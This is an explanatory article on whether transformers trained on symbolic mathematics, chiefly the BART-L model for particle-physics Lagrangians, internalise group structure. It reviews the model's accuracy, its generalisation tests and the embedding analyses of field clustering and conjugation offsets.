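# Do transformers trained on symbolic mathematics learn algebraic structure? What their embeddings show

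## What are groups and embeddings, and what would it mean for a model to internalise algebraic structure?

A transformer is a neural network that turns each symbol in a sequence into a long list of numbers (a vector) and computes its output from those vectors. Most well-known transformers learn from ordinary language. Some researchers instead train transformers only on mathematical expressions, such as sums of whole numbers, products of permutations or formulas from physics, then inspect the vectors to see whether they reflect the mathematics behind the symbols.

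A model trained on symbolic mathematics is not told the laws that the symbols obey. For example, a network that learns to add hours on a clock is given sums like 5 + 9 = 2, but not the rule that 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 must be equal. Koay, Enberg and colleagues (2025), in *Generating particle physics Lagrangians with transformers*, trained a transformer to write Lagrangians, the formulas from which physicists derive how particles behave. They concluded that it "has internalized concepts such as group representations and conjugation operations". Much of the disagreement over such results is about the word "internalized", which, unlike the mathematical terms in that quotation, has no exact definition.

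### Groups and subgroups

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set, under three rules. The operation is associative, so a(bc) = (ab)c. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on do not form a group under addition, as *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) points out, because only 0 has an inverse. Including the negative numbers gives every element an inverse and makes the set a group.

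The hour hand on a clock face has twelve whole-hour rotations, from 0 hours to 11, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. Rotating by five hours and then by nine leaves the hand where rotating by two would. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding and then discarding multiples of 12. The identity is the rotation by 0 hours, and the inverse of 5 is 7. A clock with any other number of hours, such as 67, works the same way.

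The six permutations of three objects form a group called S₃. Unlike the clock, this group is non-commutative, meaning that the order of operations matters. If a red, a green and a blue block are in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives green, blue, red, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives blue, red, green. The same six operations are also the symmetries of an equilateral triangle: three rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and three reflections. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the triangle to illustrate that rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating.

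A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, with the same operation. On the clock, 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, since adding any two of them gives one of the four. The clock has six subgroups, one for each number that divides 12. In S₃, the identity and the two cyclic shifts, which move every block along one place and bring the one at the end round to the other end, form a subgroup of three. Each swap forms a subgroup of two with the identity.

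### Representations, irreducible representations and singlets

Group elements are abstract, while a neural network handles only vectors and matrices. A representation connects the two by assigning a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Multiplying the matrices then reproduces the group's operation.

The obvious representation of the clock sends m hours to a rotation of the plane by 30m degrees. Multiplying by the complex number e^(2πim/12) produces the same rotation, so a single number is enough to represent it. *Introduction to representation theory* (Etingof, Golberg and colleagues, 2009) gives the full list of these one-number representations for a clock of any size. Each raises the complex number to a power k, which for twelve hours runs from 0 to 11. With k = 5 the hand moves 150 degrees per hour instead of 30, and the arithmetic still works. Five hours plus nine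 hours gives 750 + 1,350 = 2,100 degrees, which is the same position as the 300 degrees for two hours. The number k acts as a frequency, which is why Fourier analysis turns up in the study of networks that add on a clock. With k = 0 nothing moves, and mathematicians call this the trivial representation.

Each permutation in S₃ can act on a vector (x, y, z) by shuffling its coordinates. For example, a 3×3 matrix of zeros and ones swaps the first and last coordinates to give (z, y, x). *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* notes that all six permutations leave a vector with three equal coordinates, (x, x, x), unchanged. The line of such vectors is therefore a one-dimensional representation. The vectors whose coordinates sum to zero form the remaining plane, where the permutations act as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Swaps reflect the plane, and cyclic shifts rotate it by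 120 degrees.

That plane does not split any further, because a smaller piece would have to be a line that all six matrices map to itself. A reflection preserves only its mirror line and the line at right angles to it, and a turn of 120 degrees moves both. A representation that contains no smaller one is called irreducible. S₃ has exactly three of these: the trivial representation, the sign representation (1 for the identity and the cyclic shifts, −1 for the swaps) and the triangle representation. Etingof and colleagues prove that every complex representation of a finite group breaks up into irreducible ones, so every complex representation of S₃ is built from these three. For a commutative group, the irreducible representations are all one-dimensional. One-dimensional matrices are just numbers, and numbers commute, so only the triangle representation captures how the order of operations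 matters in S₃.

An object that the group leaves unchanged, such as (x, x, x), is a singlet. Objects that the group does change can also combine into a singlet. For example, rotating two arrows through the same angle changes both arrows but not their dot product. Koay and colleagues use this comparison to explain the central rule for Lagrangians, that every term must be a singlet even though the fields in it need not be. A field is the mathematical object that stands for a type of particle. One of the groups involved, U(1), is like a clock whose hand can turn through any angle. It multiplies a field by e^(iYθ) for any angle θ, where the rational number Y, the field's hypercharge, has the same role as k on the clock. When fields multiply, their exponents add, so the hypercharges in an allowed term must sum to zero.

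### Two meanings of conjugation

Replacing every matrix entry in a representation by its complex conjugate, so that a + bi becomes a − bi, gives another representation. On the clock, this turns k into −k and makes the hand run backwards. The representations for k = 0 and k = 6 don't change, because all their entries are 1 or −1. The irreducible representations of S₃ don't change either, because their matrices are all real. Etingof and colleagues show that a representation of a finite group is equivalent to its conjugate exactly when the trace of every matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is real.

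Physicists conjugate a field in this sense. Koay and colleagues describe it as replacing a field by one with exactly opposite quantum numbers, the labels that fix how the field transforms. Besides U(1), their Lagrangians involve the groups SU(3), for the strong nuclear force, and SU(2), for the weak force. Under SU(3), a field in the three-dimensional representation **3** goes to the conjugate representation **3̄**, which is not equivalent to **3**. Under SU(2), a representation and its conjugate are equivalent, so the label doesn't change. The hypercharge changes sign. A field labelled (**3**, **2**, +1/3) therefore has a conjugate labelled (**3̄**, **2**, −1/3). "Field conjugation" is the safer name for this when groups are also being discussed.

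Algebraists also use "conjugation" for the map that sends x to gxg⁻¹ for a fixed element g. The expression gxg⁻¹ means undoing g, doing x, then doing g. If x exchanges the red and green blocks and g exchanges green and blue, then gxg⁻¹ exchanges red and blue, which is the same sort of move with the objects relabelled. In S₃, conjugation can turn any swap into any other swap, and either cyclic shift into the other, but never a swap into a shift. It also carries whole subgroups to one another. On the clock, it leaves every element unchanged, since g + x − g = x.

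The clock has field conjugation, but gxg⁻¹ always equals x there. S₃ has no field conjugation, but gxg⁻¹ can differ from x. When physicists report that a model learned conjugation, they mean the operation that runs the clock hand backwards. In papers on networks that multiply permutations, "conjugation" usually means gxg⁻¹.

### Tokens and the two kinds of embedding

A transformer reads symbols called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary for a group can be very small. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, give each element its own token and add one more that serves as an equals sign.

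A transformer first replaces each token with a vector. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) defines an embedding as a function from the vocabulary to vectors of a fixed length d. *Transformadores* (2023), an introduction in Spanish, explains that the model stores these vectors in a matrix with one column per token. A token's embedding is its column, so it is the same wherever the token occurs. A separate matrix supplies a vector for each position in the sequence. The entries start out random, and training adjusts them.

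*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) treats one-hot encoding as a special case of an embedding. It gives each token a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. This embedding has no structure, because all tokens are equally far apart and 5 is no closer to 6 than to 11. If a learned embedding table starts out random and ends up with 5 beside 6, that arrangement came from training.

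The usual measure of "beside" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, like clock hands at 12 and 3, and −1 for opposite ones, like hands at 12 and 6. Hands at 12 and 1 have a similarity of 0.87. How much a given value tells us depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a plane can easily have a similarity of 0.5. In 1,024 dimensions, the size of the vectors in the Lagrangian model, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a similarity typically about 0.03 above or below zero.

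The vectors from the table pass through the encoder, a stack of layers that each take in and output one vector per token. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each vector. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) illustrate this with a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired or too wide. The table has only one vector for "it", but after attention the vector can differ depending on whether "it" means the chicken or the road. The vectors that leave the last layer are called encoder output vectors, and each depends on the whole input. A second stack, the decoder, uses them to generate the answer one token at a time.

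Researchers call both kinds of vector "embeddings", which causes confusion. In the Lagrangian model, a field is a string of tokens that spells out its quantum numbers, so the table has no column for a field. The column for the token 3 cannot mean much by itself either, since that token can name a representation of SU(3), name a different representation of SU(2), or serve as a digit in a hypercharge. The embeddings that Koay and colleagues analyse are therefore outputs of the final encoder layer. In a network with one token per group element, researchers can examine the table directly. A pattern in the table can only have come from training, whereas a pattern in the encoder outputs may also come from how the input was spelled.

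### Four things "internalised" can mean

Someone who says that a model has internalised a structure X may be making any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. X can be read off the vectors. *From the vector for a number on the clock, a simple formula recovers whether the number is even.*
2. The vectors are arranged the way X is. *The twelve vectors lie on a circle in clock order, so that one fixed rotation takes each to the next.*
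3. The model uses that arrangement to compute. *Turn the vector for 5 one step round the circle, change nothing else, and the model answers as if it had received 6.*
4. The model applies X to cases unlike its training data. *After training only on sums of two numbers, it gets sums of three right.*

Correct answers alone don't show that a model has internalised algebraic structure. A printed table of all 144 sums on a 12-hour clock is always right, and it gives the same result for 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a model with perfect accuracy passes the obvious test for commutativity even if it is only a look-up table.

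It can be possible to read X off the vectors even when they contain no arithmetic. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. On the one-hot table, a probe that gives even numbers a weight of 1 and odd numbers a weight of 0 identifies every even number perfectly, and a probe could do the same for any arbitrary set of numbers. Kvinge and colleagues warn that when a network receives one-hot input, a probe for subgroup membership should succeed on the raw input. A probe's score is therefore informative only when compared with the score the same probe gets without the model.

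An arrangement that mirrors X is less likely to arise automatically, because the one-hot table has no clock order. Even so, the later layers might compute their answers from other directions in the same vectors instead of from the circle. To find out, researchers have to intervene by removing the circle (an ablation) or rotating it, then check whether the answers fail or shift as the arithmetic predicts. Kvinge and colleagues sort their tests into three families: changes in performance during training, performance on unseen cases, and the structure of the internal vectors. None of these tests alters a vector to see how the output changes, so even good results on all three wouldn't show whether the model uses the structure.

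The last claim depends heavily on what counts as unlike the training data. Withholding the sum 5 + 9 while leaving in 5 + 8 and 6 + 9 is a mild test. Withholding the number 9 altogether is much more severe, because the model then has no examples from which to learn what the token 9 stands for. Someone who knows that order doesn't matter in addition can do something comparable by applying the rule to two seven-digit numbers they have never seen. The test also measures only outputs. A model could pass it by a method that leaves no circle in its vectors, or leaves one that nobody has thought to look for, so the fourth claim can be true of a model for which nobody has shown the second.

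## How does a transformer learn to write particle physics Lagrangians, and does it respect their symmetries?

Koay and colleagues train a transformer to write the Lagrangian for a given list of fields. The correct Lagrangian contains every term that the symmetry groups SU(3), SU(2) and U(1) allow, and no others. Leaving out an allowed term is therefore as wrong as including a forbidden one, although only the forbidden term breaks a symmetry.

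The fields are either scalars or fermions. Scalars, such as the Higgs field, have spin 0. Fermions, such as the quarks and the electron, have spin 1/2 and are either left-handed or right-handed. Each field has a kinetic term, which contains derivatives and describes how the particle moves. Mass terms multiply two fields, and interaction terms multiply three or four. A further requirement, renormalisability, limits interactions to those among three or four scalars, or between two fermions and one scalar (a Yukawa term). The particles that carry forces don't appear in the list, because the derivatives in the kinetic terms already account for them.

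### Checking one term against three groups

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, contains a Yukawa term that connects the up quark to the Higgs field:

−y_u Q̄_L φ̃ u_R + h.c.

Here y_u is a number that sets the strength of the interaction, and "h.c." stands for the Hermitian conjugate, a second copy of the term with every field conjugated. Q_L is the left-handed quark field, φ is the Higgs field and u_R is the right-handed up quark. The bar and the tilde mark conjugates, so the three factors have these labels:

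| Factor | SU(3) | SU(2) | Hypercharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q̄_L | **3̄** | **2** | −1/3 |
| φ̃ | **1** | **2** | −1 |
| u_R | **3** | **1** | +4/3 |
| Product | contains a singlet | contains a singlet | 0 |

For SU(3), the rule is **3̄** ⊗ **3** = **1** ⊕ **8**. Multiplying the three components of one field by the three of the other gives nine products. One combination is a singlet, and SU(3) mixes the other eight among themselves. Two **3**s cannot form a singlet, since **3** ⊗ **3** = **3̄** ⊕ **6**. For SU(2), **2** ⊗ **2** = **1** ⊕ **3**, so the quark and Higgs doublets can combine into a singlet, and the up quark is already a singlet. The hypercharges sum to −1/3 − 1 + 4/3 = 0.

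Every bar and tilde affects whether a term is allowed. With φ in place of φ̃, for example, the hypercharges would sum to 2 and the term would be forbidden. The down quark has hypercharge −2/3, so its Yukawa term needs φ, which gives −1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 0.

The three groups differ in how hard they are to learn. The training data use only three representations of SU(3) (**1**, **3** and **3̄**) and three of SU(2) (**1**, **2** and **3**). Each of these two groups has only ten possible combinations of three labels, so a model could memorise which ones contain a singlet. Hypercharge takes many more values, which makes it the best test of whether a model has learned the rule or memorised the allowed combinations.

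### How the model reads and writes fields

Spelled out as a string of tokens, a scalar with the labels (**3̄**, **2**, −1/3) becomes:

`FIELD, SPIN, 0, SU3, -, 3, SU2, 2, U1, -, 1, /, 3`

Fermions also get tokens for their handedness. If a field is a singlet under some group, the string omits that group. For example, the sample input on the model's public download page, *BART-Lagrangian* (Koay, Enberg and colleagues, 2025), starts with a Higgs-like scalar, which has no SU3 token. The full vocabulary has only 39 tokens.

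With this spelling, the input includes the representation labels, so the model doesn't have to infer that a quark is in the **3** of SU(3), only what follows from that. Koay and colleagues considered giving every field its own symbol but decided this would make the method less flexible. It would also have been a harder test, because the model would have had to infer each field's representations from the terms where the field appears.

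The output uses the same spelling, but each object in a term also gets an arbitrary ID number, and a list at the end of the term gives the IDs of the objects whose indices should be summed together. The IDs are assigned at random in the training data. Even on Lagrangians from its training set, the model often chooses different IDs from those in the expected answer, which Koay and colleagues take as a strong sign that it has learned that the names of summed indices don't matter. Training on random IDs made this almost unavoidable. Using the IDs consistently within a term is harder, but the model rarely fails at it. It chose all the right objects in 96.4% of test Lagrangians, and in 96.3% it also connected them all correctly.

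The model also has to write conjugates, because a kinetic term contains both a field and its conjugate. To write the conjugate, it must flip the signs of the SU(3) label and the hypercharge. In *BART-L*, a talk that gave the model its short name, Koay (2025) said that it learned concepts such as conjugation "despite not being explicitly trained for them". Nothing in the data names the operation, but almost every training example requires the model to carry it out, which matters when interpreting the traces of conjugation in its vectors.

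### The training data and how much they cover

An ordinary computer program can already do this task without error. Koay and colleagues produced their training data with AutoEFT, a program that finds all the allowed interactions among given fields, and added the kinetic and mass terms with their own code. They study how a transformer learns symbolic mathematics, with the long-term aim of building a general model for theoretical physics. BART-L uses the existing BART design, with twelve encoder layers, twelve decoder layers and about 357 million parameters. It started from random weights and was trained only on Lagrangians.

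They trained two versions of the model, each on a different dataset. The "uniform" dataset spreads its examples as evenly as possible over the number and properties of the fields. The "sampled" dataset, with about 280,000 Lagrangians, is weighted towards short ones. A quarter have one field, a quarter have two, a quarter have three, 11% have four, and 7% each have five and six. It also includes extra three-field interactions, which are rare when fields are chosen at random. About half of its Lagrangians with more than two fields contain a three-field interaction.

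An anonymous referee who reviewed Koay and colleagues' paper for *SciPost Physics* in August 2025 found it hard to judge whether this was a large dataset, and asked what fraction of all possible Lagrangians it contained. We can estimate this roughly from the way the fields are built. Hypercharges are fractions in lowest terms with numerators from −9 to 9 and denominators from 1 to 9, which makes 111 values. There are three options for SU(3), three for SU(2), and three for the type of field (scalar, left-handed fermion or right-handed fermion), so there are 2,997 possible fields.

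The sampled dataset has about 70,000 one-field examples, enough to show each field more than twenty times. There are about 4.5 million pairs of different fields, so its 70,000 two-field examples cover less than 2% of them. For six fields, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations and fewer than 20,000 examples. Treating a field and its conjugate as the same would reduce the number of six-field combinations only by a factor of 64.

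The model can't have memorised whole Lagrangians on that scale, but it could have memorised their parts. The hypercharges in a three-field term must sum to zero, so two of them determine the third. With 111 possible hypercharges, there are at most 111 × 111 = 12,321 valid ordered triples, and fewer in practice because the third value must also be one of the 111. About 70,000 Lagrangians in the sampled dataset contain a three-field interaction, which is more than five per triple on average, although they won't be evenly spread. A model that had seen nearly all the triples could write correct terms for new lists of fields without adding fractions.

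### Accuracy on new Lagrangians

For testing, Koay and colleagues generated about 64,000 Lagrangians that neither model had seen, half from each way of choosing fields. Their score ignores the order of terms, which has no physical meaning:

score = (correct terms − surplus terms) / expected terms

The surplus is how many more terms the model writes than the correct answer has. If the correct answer has ten terms and the model writes twelve, nine of them correct, it scores (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7.

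The sampled model gave a perfect answer for 92.0% of the test set and the uniform model for 93.2%. Each did better on its own kind of data, with the uniform model, for example, getting 96.6% on uniform examples and 89.9% on sampled ones. Both were right more than 97% of the time when the Lagrangian had no three-field interaction. Most of the difficulty is in three-field terms, and the sampled model handled these better because it was trained on more of them.

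The Standard Model was harder. With one generation of particles it has six matter fields, and the sampled model's best score on it was 0.77. The Lagrangian has six Yukawa terms, one each for the up quark, the down quark and the electron, plus their Hermitian conjugates, and the model usually left out four of them. It scored perfectly on the three quark fields alone, but adding the Higgs field, which makes the quark Yukawa terms possible, lowered its best score to 0.86. Koay and colleagues note that training Lagrangians rarely contained more than one or two Yukawa terms, and expect that training on some examples with many of them would fix the problem. They may well be right, but someone who had learned the rule from the up-quark example could apply it three times in one Lagrangian without separate practice.

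The model's answers also depend on the order in which the fields are listed, which should make no difference. The score of 0.77 is for the best order of the six Standard Model fields, and the average over all orders is 0.74. The gap was larger for one theory with three fields, including a hypothetical particle called a leptoquark, where the model had a perfect score with the best order and averaged 0.86. The model's design does not make its answers independent of field order, and it learned this symmetry only partly in training.

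### More fields than in training

Koay and colleagues trained the sampled model on lists of at most six fields and also tested it on lists of seven to ten. They generated 1,000 Lagrangians for each length and checked whether the hypercharges summed to zero in every term. All of the two-field Lagrangians passed. The share that passed fell to 95.3% at four fields, 91.4% at six and 89.5% at seven, then stayed at about 87% from eight to ten.

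More than 99% of the outputs at every length were also "reasonable", meaning they passed a check on form that a wrong Lagrangian can still pass. The check requires, for instance, that an SU(2) label isn't a fraction and that every ID in the list of sums belongs to an object in the term.

Hypercharge conservation is a limited measure too, since it doesn't count missing terms. A model that wrote only kinetic terms would conserve hypercharge perfectly. Missing terms are the main failure on long lists. Even with ten fields, at least 70% of the terms the model writes are correct on average, but it writes too few, and it sometimes mixes the labels of one field with those of another. It rarely uses more than seven or eight different fields, so its answer to a ten-field list is in effect an answer to a shorter one. This may partly explain why conservation levels off after eight fields.

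Koay and colleagues attribute the limit at six fields to the encoder, which reads the whole input at once. Networks of this kind are known to be poor at picking out one region of a sequence and counting within it. The referee asked whether six fields was special or whether the limit would move if the training data had longer lists. Only retraining the model on such data could answer that. But hypercharge conservation already declines between two fields and three.

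### Writing 1/2 as 2/4

The most informative test changes how the input is written without changing the physics. All the fractions in training were in lowest terms, so the model had seen 1/2 but never 2/4, 3/6 or 4/8. Koay and colleagues replaced hypercharges with equivalent unreduced fractions, such as 2/2 for 1 and 6/4 for 3/2, which leaves the allowed terms the same. Many of the altered Lagrangians came from the training set, so the model had already learned their answers with the fractions in lowest terms.

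With a single field in the input, the model made no mistakes in all 1,404 possible cases. With more fields it did much worse. These are the results when every field has an unfamiliar fraction:

| Fields | Perfect Lagrangian | Charges all copied correctly | Hypercharge conserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.1% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 40.7% | 82.4% | 87.7% |
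| 6 | 28.8% | 65.3% | 79.7% |

In the two-field row, the model almost always copied the strange fractions correctly, and the terms it wrote almost always conserved hypercharge, yet nearly half of its Lagrangians were wrong. Most of those errors must therefore be about which terms to include, with the model able to copy a fraction such as 2/4 without recognising what it can combine with.

Most of the errors are in the three-field terms. When a Lagrangian contained such a term and all its fields had unfamiliar fractions, the model was right only about 20% of the time. On Lagrangians without three-field terms, it still did reasonably well, in some cases slightly better than with ordinary fractions.

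Koay and colleagues explain this by the arithmetic each term requires. In a mass term, and in most four-field terms, the hypercharges cancel in pairs, as in a − a + b − b = 0. The model can write these by matching each charge with its opposite, without knowing what numbers the tokens stand for, so the method works as well for 2/4 as for 1/2. A three-field term requires a + b + c = 0, as with −1/3, −1 and 4/3, where no two charges cancel. They think the model probably memorised the combinations from training instead of learning to add.

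This explanation is plausible because the training data had enough examples to include most of the triples. Pairing also explains why the table shows that, with five or six fields, the model conserves hypercharge more often than it copies the charges correctly. Koay and colleagues read this as a sign that the model still attempts to enforce conservation even when it gets the charges wrong. But the charges also sum to zero if the model gives a field the wrong charge and gives the field's conjugate the opposite of that charge.

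The result rules out a general method for fractions that works from the numerator and denominator, but it does not quite prove that the model can't add. Nothing in the model's training showed that 2/4 and 1/2 are the same number, so a model that could add familiar fractions perfectly might still fail this test. A fairer test of addition would keep certain triples of ordinary fractions out of the training data, then check whether the model writes the terms that need them. The test sets behind the 92.0% and 93.2% figures exclude Lagrangians that occurred in training, which is a much weaker restriction because a new Lagrangian can be made entirely of familiar triples.

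Koay and colleagues suggest feeding hypercharges to the model as continuous numbers instead of strings of digits. In a later paper, *Steering in Theory Space*, Koay, Favero and Krippendorf (2026) report that they could move the model from Lagrangians that violate charge conservation to ones that respect it, without retraining, by steering its internal activations along a chosen direction. They also found failures, which they attribute to the limited size of the model and the dataset. Camargo-Molina (2026), in *Refining Transformers for Structured Equation Generation in Physics*, calls both "too limited for a clean study of theory space" and plans larger, more controlled models to separate real physics from artefacts of training.

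### Building the symmetry in

A model can also respect these symmetries without learning them. Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, present a transformer called ALBERT, which proposes whole theories, including their particles, and compares them with experiment. It has 25 million parameters. At each step the network gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score Lᵢ, and a hand-written grammar adds a second number Mᵢ before the program turns the scores into probabilities:

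Pᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/T + Mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/T + Mⱼ)

T is a constant that controls how strongly the program favours high-scoring tokens. Mᵢ is 0 for tokens that the grammar permits at that point and −∞ for all others, which makes their probability exactly zero. If the next token must be a representation of SU(3), for instance, ALBERT cannot write a hypercharge there, whatever the network's scores. Alexander and colleagues designed the grammar to produce only Lagrangians with the required symmetries.

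BART-L has no such safeguard, so its mistakes are evidence about what it learned. When it conserves hypercharge, training must have taught it something that produces this result, even if only a list. ALBERT's perfect record is no evidence about what its network learned, because choosing at random among the permitted tokens respects the symmetries just as well. Alexander and colleagues produced the 100,000 theories in its first training set that way.

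ALBERT still had to learn one hypercharge rule that its grammar doesn't guarantee. In a consistent quantum theory, the cubes of all the fermions' hypercharges must sum to zero, with right-handed fermions counted negatively. Alexander and colleagues rewarded the network for satisfying this rule and two other conditions. Within 15 rounds of this training, more than 95% of its theories passed all the checks. The training changed the network's behaviour, but the change may not involve arithmetic either. ALBERT can choose its own particles, and a left-handed and a right-handed fermion with the same hypercharge Y contribute Y³ − Y³ = 0. It can therefore satisfy the rule by matching equal charges, which is also enough for BART-L's mass terms.

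## What did the Lagrangian model's embeddings show about representations and conjugation?

BART-L's answers don't show whether it represents conjugation in any general way or only matches strings such as 1/3 and −1/3. Schmidt (2026), in *Fine-tuning Small Language Models for Particle-Physics Lagrangian Generation*, fine-tuned a general language model with three billion parameters on much the same task. More than 95% of its Lagrangians had all the right objects and connections, but Schmidt also called it an open question whether the model captures general physical principles or mainly relies on statistical regularities in how the data are written.

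Koay and colleagues looked for further evidence in BART-L's internal vectors by plotting how the vectors for different fields cluster, then measuring the direction from each field to its conjugate. Their claim that the model internalised group representations and conjugation is based on these two analyses.

### One vector per field

The vectors that Koay and colleagues call "input embeddings" in their abstract are outputs of the encoder's last layer, not token embeddings. In the July 2025 version of the paper, they specify that they took the output for the start token, a marker that opens every input. In the first version, from January 2025, they named only the layer. Each input contained a single field, so each field has one vector of 1,024 numbers.

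The start token is the same in every input, so its initial embedding is the same for a quark as for the Higgs field. Any difference between the encoder's output vectors for that token comes through attention from the tokens that describe the field. The output vector is therefore a sort of summary of the field, but the decoder doesn't have to rely on it, because it also receives a vector for each of the descriptive tokens. The scalar (**3̄**, **2**, −1/3), for example, has thirteen of them.

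Koay and colleagues analysed only the sampled model. The uniform model was poorly suited to studying conjugation because all the hypercharges in its input fields were positive, so it never received both a field and its conjugate unless the hypercharge was zero. The sampled model received both, and its many one-field training examples almost certainly covered nearly every possible field. The analysis therefore concerns how the model arranges inputs it was trained on.

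### How the fields cluster

Koay and colleagues plotted the vectors by reducing them from 1,024 dimensions to three with a method called t-SNE. It turns the distances between the original points into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. It then moves the points in three dimensions until a similar calculation there gives similar probabilities. The resulting map is meant to keep neighbours together, but the distances between clusters can be misleading.

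Colouring the points by each kind of label gave these patterns:

| Label | Pattern in the t-SNE map |
|---|---|
| Spin | Scalars and fermions form separate clusters, and the fermion cluster divides into left-handed and right-handed parts |
| SU(3) and SU(2) | Singlets tend to be in a central region, with other fields towards the sides |
| Hypercharge | Integers tend to be near the centre of the clusters, with fractions on the outside |

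Most of these divisions matter for writing Lagrangians. For example, a term can contain three scalars, but fermions can only appear in pairs. A singlet under SU(3) adds no SU(3) requirement to a term, while a triplet can only appear with other fields that transform under SU(3).

The division between integers and fractions, by contrast, depends on convention. Some physicists halve every hypercharge, which turns the Higgs field's 1 into 1/2 without changing the physics. This pattern is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything about the representations of U(1).

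Koay and colleagues take the clusters as a sign that the model learned the relationships between types of field and their symmetries. But if the triplets lie apart from the singlets, that shows only that the model distinguishes the two labels, which were already in its input. The triplet label stands for the way SU(3) mixes a field's three components, and the consequence for Lagrangians is that **3̄** ⊗ **3** contains a singlet while **3** ⊗ **3** does not. A map of separate fields can't show whether the vectors reflect a rule for combining fields. Conjugation is a better test because it relates one field to another.

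### From word analogies to conjugation offsets

The test comes from research on language, where directions between word vectors sometimes correspond to relationships between words. The standard example is "king is to man as queen is to woman". If the vectors reflect this analogy, subtracting "man" from "king" should give roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen":

v(king) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(woman)

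Both differences, or offsets, then point in a direction that corresponds to royalty. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on directions inside a different particle physics model, traces the search for such directions to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. Park and colleagues formalized the idea in 2024 as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions.

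Koay and colleagues apply the method to a field F and its conjugate Fᶜ. The conjugation offset is

v_C = v(F) − v(Fᶜ)

One example pairs the scalar (**3**, **2**, +1) with (**3̄**, **2**, −1). Another pairs a right-handed fermion (**1**, **3**, −4/3) with a left-handed fermion (**1**, **3**, +4/3). Conjugating a fermion therefore switches its handedness, which a scalar doesn't have.

They then measure how well the offsets of different fields line up, using cosine similarity. Suppose that the vectors had only three coordinates and that two fields had these values, which are invented for illustration:

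| | Field | Conjugate | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 5) | (−1, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 0) |
| B | (1, 4, 1) | (−1, 4, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |

The cosine similarity of the two offsets is

s = (2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

The two fields have quite different embeddings, but the main effect of conjugating either one is to change the first coordinate from 1 to −1. Each offset also has a smaller component of its own, which reduces the similarity between the offsets from 1 to 0.8.

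The test has to treat conjugation differently from royalty because conjugating a field twice gives back the original field. If adding a fixed vector turned every field into its conjugate, adding it twice would have to return the original field, which is possible only if the vector is zero. So conjugation can't be a fixed shift, but it can act like a reflection. In the example, conjugation moves A from 1 to −1 along the first axis and moves A's conjugate in the opposite direction, from −1 to 1.

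Koay and colleagues note that the choice of which to call the field and which the conjugate is largely a convention. Swapping these labels for A would reverse its offset and change the similarity from 0.8 to −0.8. They use the absolute value |s|, which is the same either way, so they are testing for a shared axis.

### How the result changed between January and July

The two versions of the paper report noticeably different results:

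| | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the vectors | Reduced to three dimensions by t-SNE, then normalised | No mention of t-SNE for this test |
| Conjugation offsets, all fields | Peak near 1 | Peaks near 0 and near 0.8 |
| Fermions and scalars | Not separated | Fermions peak near 1, scalars show a weaker preference |
| Offsets between random fields | Evenly distributed | Broad plateau |
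| Offsets between random strings of tokens | Not tested | Sharp peak at 0 |

In January, Koay and colleagues explained why they had reduced the vectors to three dimensions before comparing them. Vectors in a high-dimensional space are very likely to be perpendicular, which would make the original vectors less informative. In three dimensions, similarities between unrelated directions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They found this even spread for randomly paired fields, so the peak near 1 for conjugates looked like a clear contrast.

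In July, they defined the offsets directly from the embedding vectors. The results also suggest that they used all 1,024 dimensions. One of the new baselines subtracts the vector for one string of randomly chosen vocabulary tokens from the vector for another, with each string no longer than the spelling of a field. The similarities between these offsets peak sharply at 0, as expected for unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions but not in three.

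With this change, the similarities between conjugation offsets no longer have a single peak near 1 for all fields. Many pairs of offsets are close to perpendicular, and many others have a similarity of about 0.8. The similarities for pairs of fermions still peak near 1, so most of the low values presumably come from pairs that include a scalar.

The July evidence covers fewer fields but is stronger for fermions. In three dimensions, two unrelated directions have a similarity above 0.8 one time in five, but in 1,024 dimensions they practically never do.

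Offsets between random fields provide another baseline. In July, their similarities form a broad plateau, whereas unrelated directions would give a peak at 0. Koay and colleagues say this is expected because the vectors all represent fields. The plateau means that differences between fields tend to lie along a limited number of directions, so two offsets can often be fairly similar even when neither is related to conjugation. The fermions' peak near 1 stands out against the plateau, but the scalars' weaker preference is harder to interpret.

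Both versions use the criterion that a peak near 1 would indicate a preferred axis. In January the offsets of all fields together met it, and in July only the fermions clearly did. Koay and colleagues kept the abstract's general claim about conjugation, although in the body of the July version they specify that the axis is for fermions. They also argue that the similarity shouldn't be exactly 1 for every pair, because the vectors also have to reflect the many other ways fields are related. This is reasonable, but it leaves unclear how low the similarities would have to be to count against the claim.

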